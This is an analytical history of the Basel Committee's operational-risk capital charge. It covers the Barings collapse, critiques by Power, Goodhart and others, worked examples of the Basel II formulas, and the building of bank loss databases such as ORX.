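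The new framework would have three "pillars": minimum capital requirements, supervisory review of each bank's capital, and disclosure of information that would let investors judge a bank. Most of the detail concerned credit risk. The Committee wanted to replace the crude weights of 1988 with weights based on credit ratings, so that loans to very sound companies would need less capital than before and loans to some weak ones would need more. Some banks might use their internal ratings instead.

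The Basel Committee also proposed an explicit capital charge for "other risks, principally operational risk". It said these risks had grown and were "too important not to be treated separately". It had no formula yet and was "exploring practical ways" to design one. Banks and others had until the end of March 2000 to comment.

The proposed charge for operational risk attracted less notice than the changes to credit risk. *Operational Risk: Too Big to Ignore*, an article in the trade magazine Bank Director, described it as "buried deep" in a 62-page document and warned that it could cost the world's hundred largest banks as much as $126 billion. That figure can only have been a rough guess, because the proposal included no formula. John Hawke, who headed the OCC, the American regulator of national banks, said the main issue was finding a charge that supervisors could apply consistently to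 banks with different business strategies.

### Cause or illustration

It is tempting to draw a straight line from Leeson to this proposal. The dates show a less direct route.

| Date | Step | What it offered against operational risk |
|---|---|---|
| July 1994 | Basel Committee's guidelines on derivatives | Internal controls |
| February 1995 | Collapse of Barings | |
| May 1995 | Windsor Declaration | Sharing of information |
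| January 1996 | Market risk amendment | Nothing directly |
| September 1998 | Survey of banks and internal control framework | Internal controls; further monitoring |
| December 1998 | Task force on the Accord | |
| June 1999 | Proposal for a new Accord | A capital charge, without a formula |

Power calls it "industry mythology" that Leeson unwittingly invented operational risk. In his account, the Committee was already reconsidering the scope of the 1988 Accord when Barings failed. Regulators then used Barings and Daiwa to give the new category a history, with Barings as the standard example. Once the category existed, people could describe earlier disasters as cases of operational risk.

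Several facts support Power's view that the collapse of Barings in 1995 did not create the category of operational risk. An American group of accounting bodies had used the term "operations risk" in 1991, and the Basel Committee defined it in July 1994, seven months before Barings fell. The Committee also set up a task force on models in 1994. Power looked at the annual reports of ten major banks and found that eight first mentioned operational risk in 1998 or later, at least three years after Barings. He describes this sample as non-systematic, but if Barings had created the category, one might expect the banks to have mentioned it sooner.

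Other evidence fits Power's account less well. The work under way before Barings concerned derivatives, market risk and models. Neither the 1994 guidelines nor the 1998 survey and control principles propose a capital charge for operational risk, and the task force that did propose one was formed almost four years after the collapse. If the "regulatory discussion" that he says was well under way was about such a charge, these documents don't show it.

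He may also give the Committee too much credit for using the scandals as history. According to Phillips, management consultants were selling advice on "operational risk" by December 1996, two and a half years before the June 1999 proposal, with Barings and Sumitomo as examples. Price Waterhouse had compiled a database of severe operational failures in all kinds of companies, with losses totalling $700 billion. Barclays had a director of group operational risk, Paul Dorey, who had gone to Shell and the nuclear industry for advice, and the bank put operational risk at 15 per cent of its total exposure. A spokesman for the chemical company ICI thought the idea was "old-fashioned common sense". The scandals, then, helped consultants and some banks promote the category before regulators required capital for it.

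### Replacing a shrinking cushion

In *Operational Risk* (2001), Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, gave another explanation for the charge, in which rogue traders hardly matter. The Committee wanted to encourage banks to measure credit and market risk better, so it offered them lower capital requirements for doing so. If many banks accepted, the average amount of capital in the system would fall, which the authorities did not want. Goodhart therefore called the new emphasis on operational risk "partly, just a smoke-screen" for an add-on that would restore the lost capital.

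Under the 1988 rules, the invented bank needs capital of £39.2 million. If better measurement cuts the requirement by a fifth, to about £31.4 million, supervisors have to add £7.8 million to keep the total unchanged. If the cut is only a tenth, they have to add £3.9 million. Like the old cushion, neither add-on depends on the quality of the bank's controls.

The Committee's statements partly confirm this. In June 1999 it said that the new framework should "at least maintain" the overall level of capital in the banking system. Goodhart also cited the Committee's 2001 admission that closer measurement would shrink the buffer. Power, who quotes Goodhart's remark, points out that when the Committee tested its proposals on banks in 2002, one of its two aims was to check that total capital would stay about the same.

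If the capital required for credit risk had also been covering fraud and error, a regulator who reduced it had good reason to ask for something in its place. The Committee gave this reason openly, so "smoke-screen" is too strong a word. In 2001 it also cited outsourcing, specialised processing, complex products and banks' dependence on fast-changing technology as signs that risks other than credit and market risk were growing. It did not list rogue trading, and the press release of June 1999 does not mention Barings or any other scandal.

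Goodhart's explanation best accounts for the timing. In September 1998 the Committee, having heard from banks that they could not yet measure operational risk, was content to keep watching. By the following June it wanted a capital charge. In the meantime it had begun to rewrite the rules for credit risk, and had to decide what would happen to the capital that banks held under the old ones. Nothing in the published record suggests that measurement had improved in those nine months, or that a new rogue trader had changed anyone's mind.

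The scandals probably had more influence on which "other risks" the Committee chose to charge for. They had led it to study internal control, and its Sub-group then asked banks about operational risk in particular. By 1999 operational risk was a named category with some specialist managers and several famous examples, but it still had no agreed definition and very little data.

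## The Basel II capital charge and the case against it, 2001 to 2004

The proposal of June 1999 had no formula for the charge. In January 2001 the Basel Committee suggested the first one, which set the charge at about 20 per cent of the minimum capital that banks already needed. It took the figure from a small sample of banks that calculated their own capital needs for each risk and had, on average, assigned a fifth of the total to operational risk. Goodhart thought this was typical of financial regulators, who without theory or evidence tend to "go and ask what best practice banks do" and then impose it on everyone. He also suspected that the banks had each defined operational risk differently.

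### From 20 per cent to 12

The Committee offered banks three methods. Under the simplest, a bank would hold capital equal to about 30 per cent of its gross income, which is roughly what it earns from interest, fees and trading before running costs. The second divided the bank into seven business lines and measured the size of each with a measure suited to it, such as the value of the payments it settled or the funds it managed. Under the third, banks would report the frequency and size of their losses, and supervisors would multiply the resulting expected loss by a fixed factor. The Committee wanted a typical bank's charge to fall with each more advanced method, as a reward for better measurement. It conceded that there was not yet enough data to set the factors for the third method.

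Many bankers disliked the whole idea. According to the textbook *Risk Management and Financial Institutions*, the head of one large international bank called it "the dopiest thing I have ever seen". Supervisors answered with a list of more than 100 operational losses at banks, each above $100 million, including those at Barings and Daiwa. The list showed that such losses were not especially rare across the industry, but it did not show whether a capital charge would reduce them.

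The banks had more success in disputing the size of the charge. In September 2001 the Basel Committee's working paper *Regulatory Treatment of Operational Risk* (2001) cut the target from 20 to 12 per cent of minimum capital and gave them another month to comment. PLANSPONSOR's *Basel Committee Backs Off Capital Standard Proposal* (2001) reported that the cut followed protests from the industry. The Committee itself, as quoted in Calomiris and Herring's *The Regulation of Operational Risk in Investment Management Companies* (2002), said that differences of definition had made the 20 per cent figure too high. Keeping it would have raised the total capital of the banking system, which the Committee had promised to hold steady. The two accounts are compatible, since the industry's complaints had included the 20 per cent assumption.

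The timetable also slipped. In *Basel Committee Proposals for Operational Risk*, Cole (2001) expected a final accord in the second half of 2002 and a start in 2005. The central bank governors and chief supervisors of the Group of Ten did not endorse the text until 26 June 2004 (BIS, *G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse the publication*, 2004). Banks that wanted to use their own models for operational risk had to wait until the end of 2007.

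| | January 2001 | September 2001 | June 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses covered | Direct and some indirect | "Loss", without further description | The same |
| Target share of minimum capital | 20% | 12% | None in the formula |
| Simplest charge, as a share of gross income | About 30% | Not yet fixed | 15% |
| Business lines | Seven, with four different measures of size | Eight, all measured by gross income | The same, with factors of 12, 15 or 18% |
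| Most advanced method | Banks' loss data, supervisors' formula | Banks' own models | Banks' own models |

Cutting the 30 per cent factor in the same proportion as the target would have brought it to 18 per cent, so the Committee's final factor was somewhat below even its reduced proposal.

### What counts as a loss

The Basel Committee's *Part 2*, which covers minimum capital under Basel II, contains the final rules on the charge. It defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems or from external events. This includes legal risk, such as fines, damages and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. Under this definition, Daiwa's trading loss and American fine would both have counted, but not business it lost because customers no longer trusted it.

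The January 2001 version of the definition had covered "direct or indirect loss". The Committee meant to include the cost of fixing a problem but not the cost of improving controls afterwards. Banks replied that they could not tell what data to collect and might count some losses twice, and the Committee dropped the phrase. The current Basel standard still uses the shorter definition, word for word.

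### Three ways to calculate the charge

Under the Basic Indicator Approach, a bank takes its gross income for each of the past three years, leaves out any year in which the figure was zero or negative, and averages the rest:

charge = 15% × average gross income

Gross income here means net interest income (the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays) plus net income from other sources, including trading and fees. Banks leave out insurance income and "extraordinary or irregular items" and do not deduct operating expenses.

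The Standardised Approach assigns each business line one of three factors. The factor is 18 per cent for corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. It is 15 per cent for commercial banking and for agency services, such as looking after clients' securities, and 12 per cent for retail banking, asset management and retail brokerage. The bank adds up the results across business lines for each of three years and averages the totals.

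The last option, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), let a bank set the charge with its own model if its supervisor approved. The model had to estimate losses to a standard comparable to the 99.9 per cent quantile used for credit risk.

Suppose a large bank has earned gross income of €20 billion in each of the past three years. Under the first approach its charge is:

15% × 20 = €3.0 billion

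If €10 billion of the income comes from trading, €6 billion from retail banking and €4 billion from commercial banking, the charge under the second approach is:

(18% × 10) + (12% × 6) + (15% × 4) = 1.8 + 0.72 + 0.6 = €3.12 billion

To combine the charge with the credit risk requirement, the bank multiplies the charge by 12.5, the inverse of 8 per cent, and adds the result to its risk-weighted assets. A charge of €3.0 billion therefore has the same effect as €37.5 billion of extra corporate loans under the 1988 rules.

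Now suppose that one of the bank's traders also runs the office that settles the trades, as Leeson did, and the bank hires settlement staff to separate the two jobs. This removes the weakness that ruined Barings. The new salaries reduce the bank's profit, but both capital charges stay the same because gross income is calculated before operating expenses.

False profits slightly raise the capital charge. If a trader invents €300 million of profit in one year, the bank's three-year average gross income rises by €100 million. The charge then rises by €15 million under the Basic Indicator Approach, or by €18 million under the Standardised Approach, where the profit counts as trading income. It rises because the bank appears bigger, so the increase doesn't help a supervisor detect fraud. Leeson reported profits of £37.3 million for 1993 and 1994. If these had counted as trading income under the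 Standardised Approach, they would have added about £2.2 million to Barings' charge while he was hiding a loss of £208 million.

The charge may even fall when a bank discovers a fraud. The table shows the charge if the bank discovers a €3 billion trading loss and deducts it from that year's trading income.

| Charge in € billion | Basic Indicator Approach | Standardised Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | 3.000 | 3.120 |
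| Trading separated from settlement | 3.000 | 3.120 |
| One year with €300 million of false trading profit | 3.015 | 3.138 |
| One year with a €3 billion trading loss deducted from income | 2.850 | 2.940 |

If the bank treats the loss as an irregular item instead, neither charge changes. In January 2001 the Basel Committee had intended to measure income before operational losses, which would also have left the charges unchanged. According to Calomiris and Herring, the Committee was troubled by the implication that a trading unit with losses had less operational risk, and asked for suggestions. Under any of these treatments, losing billions to a rogue trader does not increase a bank's formula charge.

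### Conditions and supervisory review

The Committee relied on other parts of the framework to influence controls. Any bank could use the Basic Indicator Approach without meeting conditions, though the Committee encouraged banks using it to follow separate guidance on sound practices. To use the Standardised Approach, a bank had to satisfy its supervisor that its directors and senior managers were actively involved in overseeing operational risk. It also needed a sound system for managing the risk, and enough staff and other resources in its main businesses and in control and audit.

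Internationally active banks also needed a department responsible for operational risk, records of significant losses in each business line, regular reports to the board, and independent reviews. They had to find ways to encourage every part of the firm to manage the risk better, although the Committee's formula gave the banks themselves no such incentive.

The conditions for the AMA were similar but stricter. The operational risk department had to be independent, and the bank had to use the model's results in its daily management. The model had to account for the bank's business environment and internal controls as well as its past losses. So better controls could in principle reduce the charge under the AMA, but not under the two simpler approaches.

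None of these conditions mentions segregation of duties, which the Committee had already covered in its 1998 principles for internal control. A competent operational risk department would presumably have objected to a trader settling his own trades, but Barings' internal auditors had also objected and the bank ignored them. The conditions were useful only if the supervisor checked that managers acted on what the department told them.

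A supervisor could make a bank return to a simpler approach if it stopped meeting the conditions. For a bank with a large trading business, this punishment could perversely lower the capital charge. The charge for the bank in the example would fall from €3.12 billion to €3.0 billion. A purely retail bank of the same size, whose staff are less likely to be hiding large futures positions, would have its charge raised from €2.4 billion to €3.0 billion.

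Supervisory review, the second pillar of Basel II, was supposed to deal with such cases. In January 2001 the Basel Committee proposed that supervisors judge each bank's control environment. Banks would assess how much capital they needed for all their risks, and supervisors would expect prompt action if the assessment was poor or the capital too low. The Committee's final text told supervisors to check whether a bank's operational risk charge was credible, particularly compared with those of similar banks, and to consider action if it was not. A supervisor who found one person running both trading and settlement could therefore demand a remedy or more capital.

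British supervisors had been able to do much the same before Barings collapsed. Basel II made the practice part of an international standard and gave supervisors more information, but the response to weak controls still depended on their judgement. In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) welcomed the second pillar's flexibility but worried that a regulator might go easy on its own country's banks to give them a competitive advantage, or apply the bare minimum when a bank plainly needed more. Banks could also afford far more specialists than their supervisors.

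### Can one bank's fraud endanger others?

Governments generally let companies decide how much capital to hold against their own mistakes. Goodhart argued that regulators needed a reason to treat banks differently, and that the most important one was contagion, in which the failure of one bank causes runs on others. When a bank fails because of bad property loans, depositors can guess which other banks have made similar loans. After Leeson's fraud at Barings, they could not tell which other banks might have a trader like him. The losses at Barings fell on shareholders, managers and bondholders, and no depositor lost money. Goodhart thought shareholders and managers should choose the amount of capital if other banks are not at risk.

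Daníelsson, Embrechts and their colleagues made the same argument in their response to the Committee in May 2001. They called operational risk "purely idiosyncratic" in most cases and thought that emergency lending by a central bank could deal with any remaining danger more simply. Goodhart was one of the seven signatories, so the response was not entirely independent support for the argument.

Goodhart also acknowledged some arguments for the charge. The failure of a very large bank can disturb markets whatever its cause, and he noted that the main contagious effect of Barings' collapse was in the Osaka futures market. He accepted that a banking system with less capital may be more fragile. Two of the 21 well-known operational losses he listed involved several firms at once, one over swaps with local authorities and the other over bribery in Japan. Several banks can sell the same unsuitable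 product or break the same law, though a lone trader's fraud may have little in common with anything happening at other banks.

Deposit insurance is another reason to regulate. Calomiris and Herring opposed the charge but explained that a government guarantee gives a bank a reason to take more risk and hold less capital, because taxpayers or other banks may pay if it fails. This applies to losses from fraud as well as from bad loans. Barings' depositors escaped losses because ING took the bank over.

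Two decades later, Berger, Curti and colleagues (2022), in *Operational risk is more systemic than you think*, used supervisory data on large American banking groups and found that operational losses increase systemic risk, the danger to the financial system as a whole. A 2020 draft by Berger and colleagues, with a sample from 2002 to 2016, traced part of the effect to the fall in the market value of the banks that suffered the losses.

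In slides on an early version of the research, Curti reported that very large losses drove the link. It held for improper business practices, processing failures and internal fraud, the event type that covers rogue trading. It was stronger in bad economic conditions and among banks already close to distress.

These findings undermine the claim that operational losses matter only to the bank that suffers them, at least for large American banks. They also suggest that capital is useful even if it does not prevent fraud, because a bank with more capital is further from distress when a loss occurs. But the research did not test whether the Basel II charge made losses smaller or less frequent.

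### Formulas built on little data

Critics had a better case on measurement. Goodhart described the Committee's methods as a complex procedure built on a "notably shaky and fragile" database. The famous cases were too rare for anyone to estimate their probability.

The Committee largely agreed with him. In a passage Goodhart quotes from its January 2001 paper, it admitted that consultants' databases were biased towards large, public losses, while banks' own records were short, imperfect and biased towards small ones. It planned to check the results against supervisors' impressions of which businesses were riskier, and warned that any analysis was "bound to be very subjective".

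Daníelsson and colleagues went further and said that operational risk modelling was "not possible given current databases and technology". They doubted that even excellent data would solve the problem, because the frequency of large losses depends on many changing economic and business conditions. Some losses also remain unknown for years, as when a bank mis-sells a product and may not learn the cost until a court case ends. They suggested that regulators study how insurers estimate such claims.

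Calomiris and Herring reported that, in a survey for the Committee, 30 banks had recorded 27,000 losses from 1998 to 2000. These totaled €2.6 billion, an average of less than €100,000 each. The Committee wanted banks to hold capital against unexpected losses, but a record of many small losses provides little information about unexpected ones.

Calomiris and Herring also found a problem with the business lines. In September 2001 the Committee had tested whether the right factor differed among the eight lines, and could not reject the possibility that it was the same for all of them. Calomiris and Herring pointed out that, if it was the same, the Standardised Approach would give much the same answer as the simpler one. The Committee still set factors of 12, 15 and 18 per cent, and said in 2004 that it would reconsider them when it had better data.

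The Committee defended the charge by arguing that it would help produce the missing data. Banks had little reason to record their losses carefully while nothing depended on the records, and in 2001 the Committee urged them to pool what they had. It also planned to allow more advanced methods only as the data improved. This is a fair argument for a rough initial charge, and the 8 per cent requirement of 1988 had rested on no better evidence. But it does not justify treating differences of three percentage points between business lines as measurements of risk.

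Goodhart argued that a regulator who only wanted more capital in the system should admit it and use "a simple add-on". The Basic Indicator Approach was close to this. Most of the "bureaucratic paraphernalia" he disliked came with the more advanced methods.

### Insurance and rules on process

Calomiris and Herring wanted to replace the charge with private insurance and rules on process. They wrote for the Investment Company Institute, the trade association of American fund managers, while the European Union was considering extending the charge to such firms. But their argument also covered banks.

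Insurance works when losses at different firms are largely unrelated, because an insurer with many clients can then expect a fairly steady total of claims, even if it cannot predict rogue trading at any one bank. The insurer would inspect a bank's controls before offering cover and charge badly run banks more. A bank could then reduce its premium by separating trading from settlement, which did not change either of the two simpler Basel charges. Under process regulation, supervisors would require each firm to have procedures for finding and controlling its operational risks.

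Goodhart found the hope of relying on insurance "a bit far-fetched". An insured bank has less reason to be careful unless the premium accurately reflects its risk, and he did not see how an insurer could set such a premium. The insurer would have the same poor data as the regulators and would find it hard to observe how well managers controlled their staff. He cited a new policy, developed by the insurance broker Aon and the reinsurer Swiss Re, that covered fraud by outsiders but not by employees. Calomiris and Herring, however, mention the traditional "bankers blanket bond", which did cover employee theft and fraud. Neither example shows that an insurer would have covered a loss the size of Barings', or noticed account 88888 before the bank did.

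Process rules address the failures of the 1990s more directly than a capital charge does, but they are easy to satisfy on paper. Daiwa had assured American examiners in writing that it had separated its trader's duties, and Barings had promised its auditors the same. Supervisors have to test such claims and be able to penalise banks that have not kept their word. A higher capital requirement is one possible penalty, so the two approaches could work together. Basel II combined them to some extent through its conditions for the more advanced approaches and supervisory review.

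### Competition and pay

Goodhart also thought that the charge might encourage the behaviour it was meant to guard against. Shareholders expect a return on their capital, so a bank that must hold €3 billion more and wants to earn 10 per cent on it needs another €300 million of profit a year. Managers may look for this profit in riskier or less ethical business, including the deliberate mispricing of products. Goodhart presented no evidence that banks had reacted this way, and the objection is weaker if the new charge only replaces capital that the rules on credit risk used to require, because the average bank would then need no additional profit.

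The pressure would be greater on businesses that had needed little capital before. Asset management was the usual example, because clients' money is normally kept apart from the manager's own and the clients bear the investment risk. Daníelsson and colleagues imagined a bank that would need capital to run an almost riskless fund tracking a share index, while a rival outside banking would not. They expected such businesses to move out of banks.

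Calomiris and Herring feared the opposite result if the European Union applied the charge to everyone. Independent fund managers would need more capital and, unlike the largest banks, could rarely afford the models that might lower the charge. Both predictions are plausible, and which one came true would depend on how widely governments applied the rule.

Goodhart proposed changing how banks paid people. He endorsed the conclusions of a 1998 article on securities fraud by Norvald Instefjord, Patricia Jackson and William Perraudin. In their simple models, heavier penalties for dealers did not necessarily reduce fraud, because managers responded by monitoring the dealers less. The economists therefore wanted regulators to be able to penalise managers at several levels. They also wanted firms to reward managers who discovered weak controls, and to avoid tying managers' pay too closely to the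 profits their dealers reported.

Goodhart's advice was to control pay, not the capital ratio, "if you seriously want to reduce operational risk". The advice fits Barings well. Leeson's superiors wanted to pay him a large bonus for profits that did not exist, and the people best placed to question those profits had reason to be pleased with them. Goodhart suspected that most regulators would not dare to control pay. None of the qualitative conditions the Committee set for its approaches in 2004 concerns the pay of traders or their managers.

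## Building databases of operational losses, from 2000

A capital charge based on past losses only works if banks record their losses in the same way. According to a Basel Committee paper quoted in Central Banking's *Basel Committee Working Paper*, there had been "no industry standard" for doing so. The Committee therefore drew up a grid for sorting loss events. A loss event is a single operational failure, recorded with its date, type and cost. The grid has 56 cells, one for each combination of the eight business lines used in the Standardised Approach and seven event types. The examples in the table come from the Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* (2003), a copy of the Committee's list.

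| Event type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Unreported trades, embezzlement, bribes |
| External fraud | Robbery, forgery, hacking |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Discrimination, injury claims |
| Clients, products and business practices | Aggressive selling, market manipulation, money laundering |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism |
| Business disruption and system failures | Software faults, power cuts |
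| Execution, delivery and process management | Data entry errors, missed deadlines, disputes with suppliers |

Internal fraud requires intent and at least one insider. Its first subcategory, "unauthorised activity", covers deliberately failing to report trades, making types of trade without permission, and deliberately misstating the value of a position. Leeson's hidden futures belong here. The second subcategory, theft and fraud, includes forgery, so his faked confirmations would fit there.

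### One unauthorised trade

Suppose a trader may hold no more than 100 share-index futures, each gaining or losing €10 for every point the index moves. On 1 March 2006 the trader buys 2,000 and enters a fictitious sale of 1,900 to hide the excess. On 7 November a clerk tries to confirm the sale and finds that it never happened. By the time the bank has sold the contracts, the index is 450 points below the purchase price. The bank treats the 100 permitted contracts as ordinary trading, so the operational loss is:

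1,900 × €10 × 450 = €8.55 million

The bank withholds €0.55 million of the trader's pay, and its insurer pays €2 million. The record below uses the items that the Basel Committee requested from banks in 2008.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference number | 2006-0417 |
| Business line | Trading and sales |
| Event type | Internal fraud |
| Date of occurrence | 1 March 2006 |
| Date of discovery | 7 November 2006 |
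| Date of impact on the accounts | 31 December 2006 |
| Gross loss | €8.55 million |
| Loss after recoveries other than insurance | €8.00 million |
| Insurance recovery | €2.00 million |

Small changes to the facts would change how the loss was classified. If the trader had typed 2,000 instead of 20 by mistake, the loss would come from a data entry error, which falls under execution, delivery and process management. If a manager approved the position afterwards to avoid embarrassment, the €8.55 million would look like an ordinary trading loss, which is market risk, and nobody would record it as an operational loss. The trader might also disguise the loss as money owed by a client, as Leeson did in January 1995. A bank that believed this and later wrote off the debt would book a credit loss.

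Basel II had a rule for these boundaries. In capital calculations, operational losses connected with market risk counted as operational, while those connected with credit risk stayed in the credit figures if banks had traditionally recorded them there. The rule is clear enough for a hidden futures position once someone has discovered it, but less helpful for fraudulent loans. The largest case that ORX (2026), an association of financial firms, listed for July 2026 concerned Zentoshin, whose directors used false statements to obtain up to ¥112.96 billion in bank loans. ORX counts this as an operational loss, but a lender might equally treat it as a loan default.

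### A bank's own records, pools and public cases

The first source of data is the bank's own loss records. Staff report losses as they happen, or specialists search the accounts for them afterwards. These records reflect the bank's own business and controls, but one bank rarely has enough large losses to learn much from.

Banks can fill the gap by pooling their records. The British Bankers' Association set up a scheme in the United Kingdom, and the American Bankers Association planned to start collecting its members' losses in early 2003, according to Finextra's *ABA establishes operational risk committee*. A group of banks founded ORX in 2002. *ORX report rounds up loss events for members* reports that after five years ORX had 36 members and records of 63,554 events, with losses of €21.8 billion.

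Banks that pool their loss data share their failures with competitors, so ORX removes the banks' names. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, studied more than 700,000 ORX records from 74 large banks. They could see each loss's region, business line, type and dates, and whether the bank was large, medium or small, but not which bank it was. The records included only losses of at least €20,000 that appeared in the bank's accounts.

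Commercial vendors and other organisations collect cases from news reports, court papers and regulators' announcements. Researchers often use Algo FIRST and SAS OpRisk Global Data, and ORX runs a similar service, *ORX News*, alongside its confidential pool. These collections name the bank and describe what happened, which the pools cannot do. But ORX states in its disclaimer for *ORX News* that the information comes only from public sources and that ORX has not checked it with its members.

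Power saw a contradiction in pooling. The Committee's most advanced approach was supposed to reflect each bank's own risks, but a bank that fills its database with other banks' losses is largely measuring the industry's risks. Suppose a bank has three large losses of its own and takes 300 from a pool. If it then separates trading from settlement, 300 of the 303 losses still come from banks that may not have made that change. The bank could give its own losses more weight, but its estimate would then depend heavily on three events.

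### What the Committee collected

The Committee's first exercise was the survey of 30 banks that Calomiris and Herring had cited. Trading and sales accounted for less than 5 per cent of the loss events but 19.1 per cent of the cost, according to American Banker's *In Survey, Basel Tries to Quantify Operational Risk*.

The second survey, in 2002, collected individual losses from 2001. The consultants Roy-Larentry and Rivière (2003) report that 89 banks supplied 47,269 losses, an average of 531 each. For 2000, 27 banks had supplied an average of only 195 each. The banks taking part had changed, and those that had started keeping records were probably getting better at it, so operational failures are unlikely to have almost tripled in a year.

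External fraud accounted for 44 per cent of losses by number in the 2002 exercise and execution failures for 35 per cent, which left about a fifth for internal fraud and the other four types together. By value, damage to physical assets made up 29 per cent, mainly because of the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Its share was about 1 per cent in the next exercise, which showed that a single year of data was a poor guide to rare events.

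The third exercise was much larger. According to the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), 119 banks submitted 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. Most sent at least three years of data, ending in December 2007 or March 2008, so the results largely leave out the financial crisis. Only 1.6 per cent of the losses reached €20,000, but these made up 90 per cent of the total value. The table covers these larger losses. Its averages are the Committee's total amount for each year divided by the number of losses that year.

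| Event type | Share of number | Share of value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 4.2% | 6.1% | €437,000 |
| External fraud | 26.3% | 8.0% | €91,000 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 17.5% | 6.0% | €102,000 |
| Clients, products and business practices | 18.2% | 52.4% | €866,000 |
| Damage to physical assets | 1.2% | 1.4% | €350,000 |
| Business disruption and system failures | 2.0% | 1.2% | €184,000 |
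| Execution, delivery and process management | 30.6% | 24.9% | €244,000 |

Internal fraud, the event type that had made operational risk famous, caused about one-sixteenth of the recorded cost. Most of this fraud was not rogue trading. About 71 per cent of internal frauds happened in retail banking, where they cost an average of €203,000. Trading and sales had only about 32 a year among all the banks, or roughly one per bank every three to four years. These cost an average of €4.5 million, and made up 2 per cent of internal frauds by number but 24 per cent by value.

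If a bank with four years of data had suffered a loss as large as Barings', internal fraud's share of the total value of losses would have risen from 6.1 to 8.9 per cent, while its share of the number of losses would hardly have changed. Barings lost £927 million, or about €1.16 billion at the exchange rate the Committee used. Spread over four years, that loss would have added €291 million to the yearly total and tripled the yearly cost of internal fraud in trading and sales.

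In the data as a whole, the 20 largest of the 10.6 million losses made up 29.5 per cent of the total value. About a hundred losses a year in one cell of the grid (corporate finance, under clients, products and business practices) accounted for 26 per cent of the yearly cost of losses above the threshold. Several of the largest came from accounting fraud at corporate clients of North American banks.

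The records also cover insurance, which Calomiris and Herring had wanted to use in place of a capital charge. Among banks that reported insurance recoveries, more than half had received nothing for their internal frauds of €20,000 or more. Where insurers paid, the typical bank recovered 63 per cent of the loss, the lowest rate for any event type. The policies that banks held therefore paid for little internal fraud, though the records don't show what insurers would have covered if banks had bought more insurance.

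ORX now has much more data by value. Its *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion. The average loss is about €522,000 per event, compared with €312,000 for losses above €20,000 in the Committee's 2008 exercise. Neither average is adjusted for inflation. In the records that Aldasoro and colleagues studied, failures involving clients, products and business practices made up the largest share of losses by value, and processing errors were the most frequent events.

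ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* reports bank losses of €13.8 billion for 2024, well below the previous five-year average of €23.8 billion. External fraud went against the trend, with 34,445 events. It usually costs ORX's banks about €2.9 billion a year, so if 2024 was typical, it caused about a fifth of that year's losses, compared with 8 per cent in the 2008 exercise. Total losses fell again in 2025, to their lowest in five years, although the average technology failure cost nearly three times as much as before.

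### What the records leave out

Power's second complaint was that organisations collect the data their existing systems make easy to collect, rather than the data they need. The Committee's own results support him. External fraud fell from 44 per cent of losses in the 2002 exercise to 26 per cent in 2008. The Committee thought this might be because many banks already had procedures for recording external fraud before they began tracking other operational losses. The minimum loss covered by these figures also rose from €10,000 to €20,000, which may have contributed to the fall.

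The minimum loss that each bank records affects any comparison between them. In 2008 all 18 Japanese banks recorded losses below €1,000, whereas most North American banks set minimums between €5,000 and €10,000. Losses under €20,000 made up 75 per cent of the typical Japanese bank's total and 8 per cent of the typical North American bank's. Applying a common threshold of €20,000 removes this problem but excludes most of what banks record.

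Near misses are a more serious gap for anyone studying rogue trading. If the index in the example had risen by 450 points, the trader's breach would have earned the bank €8.55 million. The controls would have failed in the same way, but the bank would have had no loss to report to ORX. The dangerous weakness that Barings' auditors found in Singapore in August 1994 would not have counted as a loss event either. Power noted that the structure of the charge gave more weight to past losses than to the checks that might prevent new ones.

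Many losses also enter the records late. Aldasoro and colleagues found that banks took an average of 251 days to discover a loss and another 184 to enter it in their accounts. Internal fraud took longer to discover than most other types, presumably because the people responsible were hiding it. The second delay is visible in losses from the years before the financial crisis, which peak in 2009 by date of discovery but in 2011 by date of entry in the accounts. Totals for the latest years in any database therefore tend to be too low, which is why the researchers stopped their analysis at the end of 2017. ORX's low total for 2025 excludes any losses from that year that have not yet been discovered.

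The worst losses can go unrecorded for a decade. Under the current Basel rules, banks must calculate their average losses from ten years of data. If Daiwa had kept such a record in 1994, it would have included none of the losses Iguchi had built up over about ten years of fraud.

Collections of public cases are biased towards large losses, as the Committee had admitted in 2001, and the bias can be severe. Suppose banks suffer 1,000 frauds of €100,000 and ten of €100 million, and newspapers report ten of the small ones and nine of the large ones. The true average loss is about €1.1 million, but the average reported loss is about €47 million. A vendor can correct for this only by estimating how many small cases it has missed.

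Banks also find it hard to apply another bank's loss to their own risk. The Committee collected figures such as total assets and numbers of employees partly so that losses could be scaled by size. But Daiwa was far larger than Barings and lost less, so scaling up Leeson's loss to a bank of Daiwa's size would have produced an estimate that was far too high.

In the 2008 data, even ordinary losses varied widely between banks after adjusting for size. For every €1 billion of gross income, a quarter of the banks had fewer than 10 losses a year of €20,000 or more, and another quarter had more than 44. Relative to assets, the typical North American bank lost 28 times as much as the typical Japanese one. Some of this variation must reflect differences in business, law and controls, but a bank using another bank's anonymous records cannot tell how good that bank's controls were. Bankers objected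 similarly to using their own past losses, because a bank usually repairs the control that failed, which makes the old loss less useful for predicting future ones.

### Reasons to hide a loss

Some banks charged each business for its losses, or for capital based on them, to make its managers more careful. This also gave managers a reason to report fewer losses. A manager whose unit loses €50,000 through a mistake can pay for it out of an ordinary budget. The bank's profit is the same either way, but the loss never enters the database, and the unit avoids a higher charge and perhaps a smaller bonus.

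Power expected operating departments to hide operational losses or relabel them as credit or market losses. He thought other departments might exaggerate theirs to get more resources, while in-house lawyers and personnel staff had no reason to conceal near misses that made their work look important.

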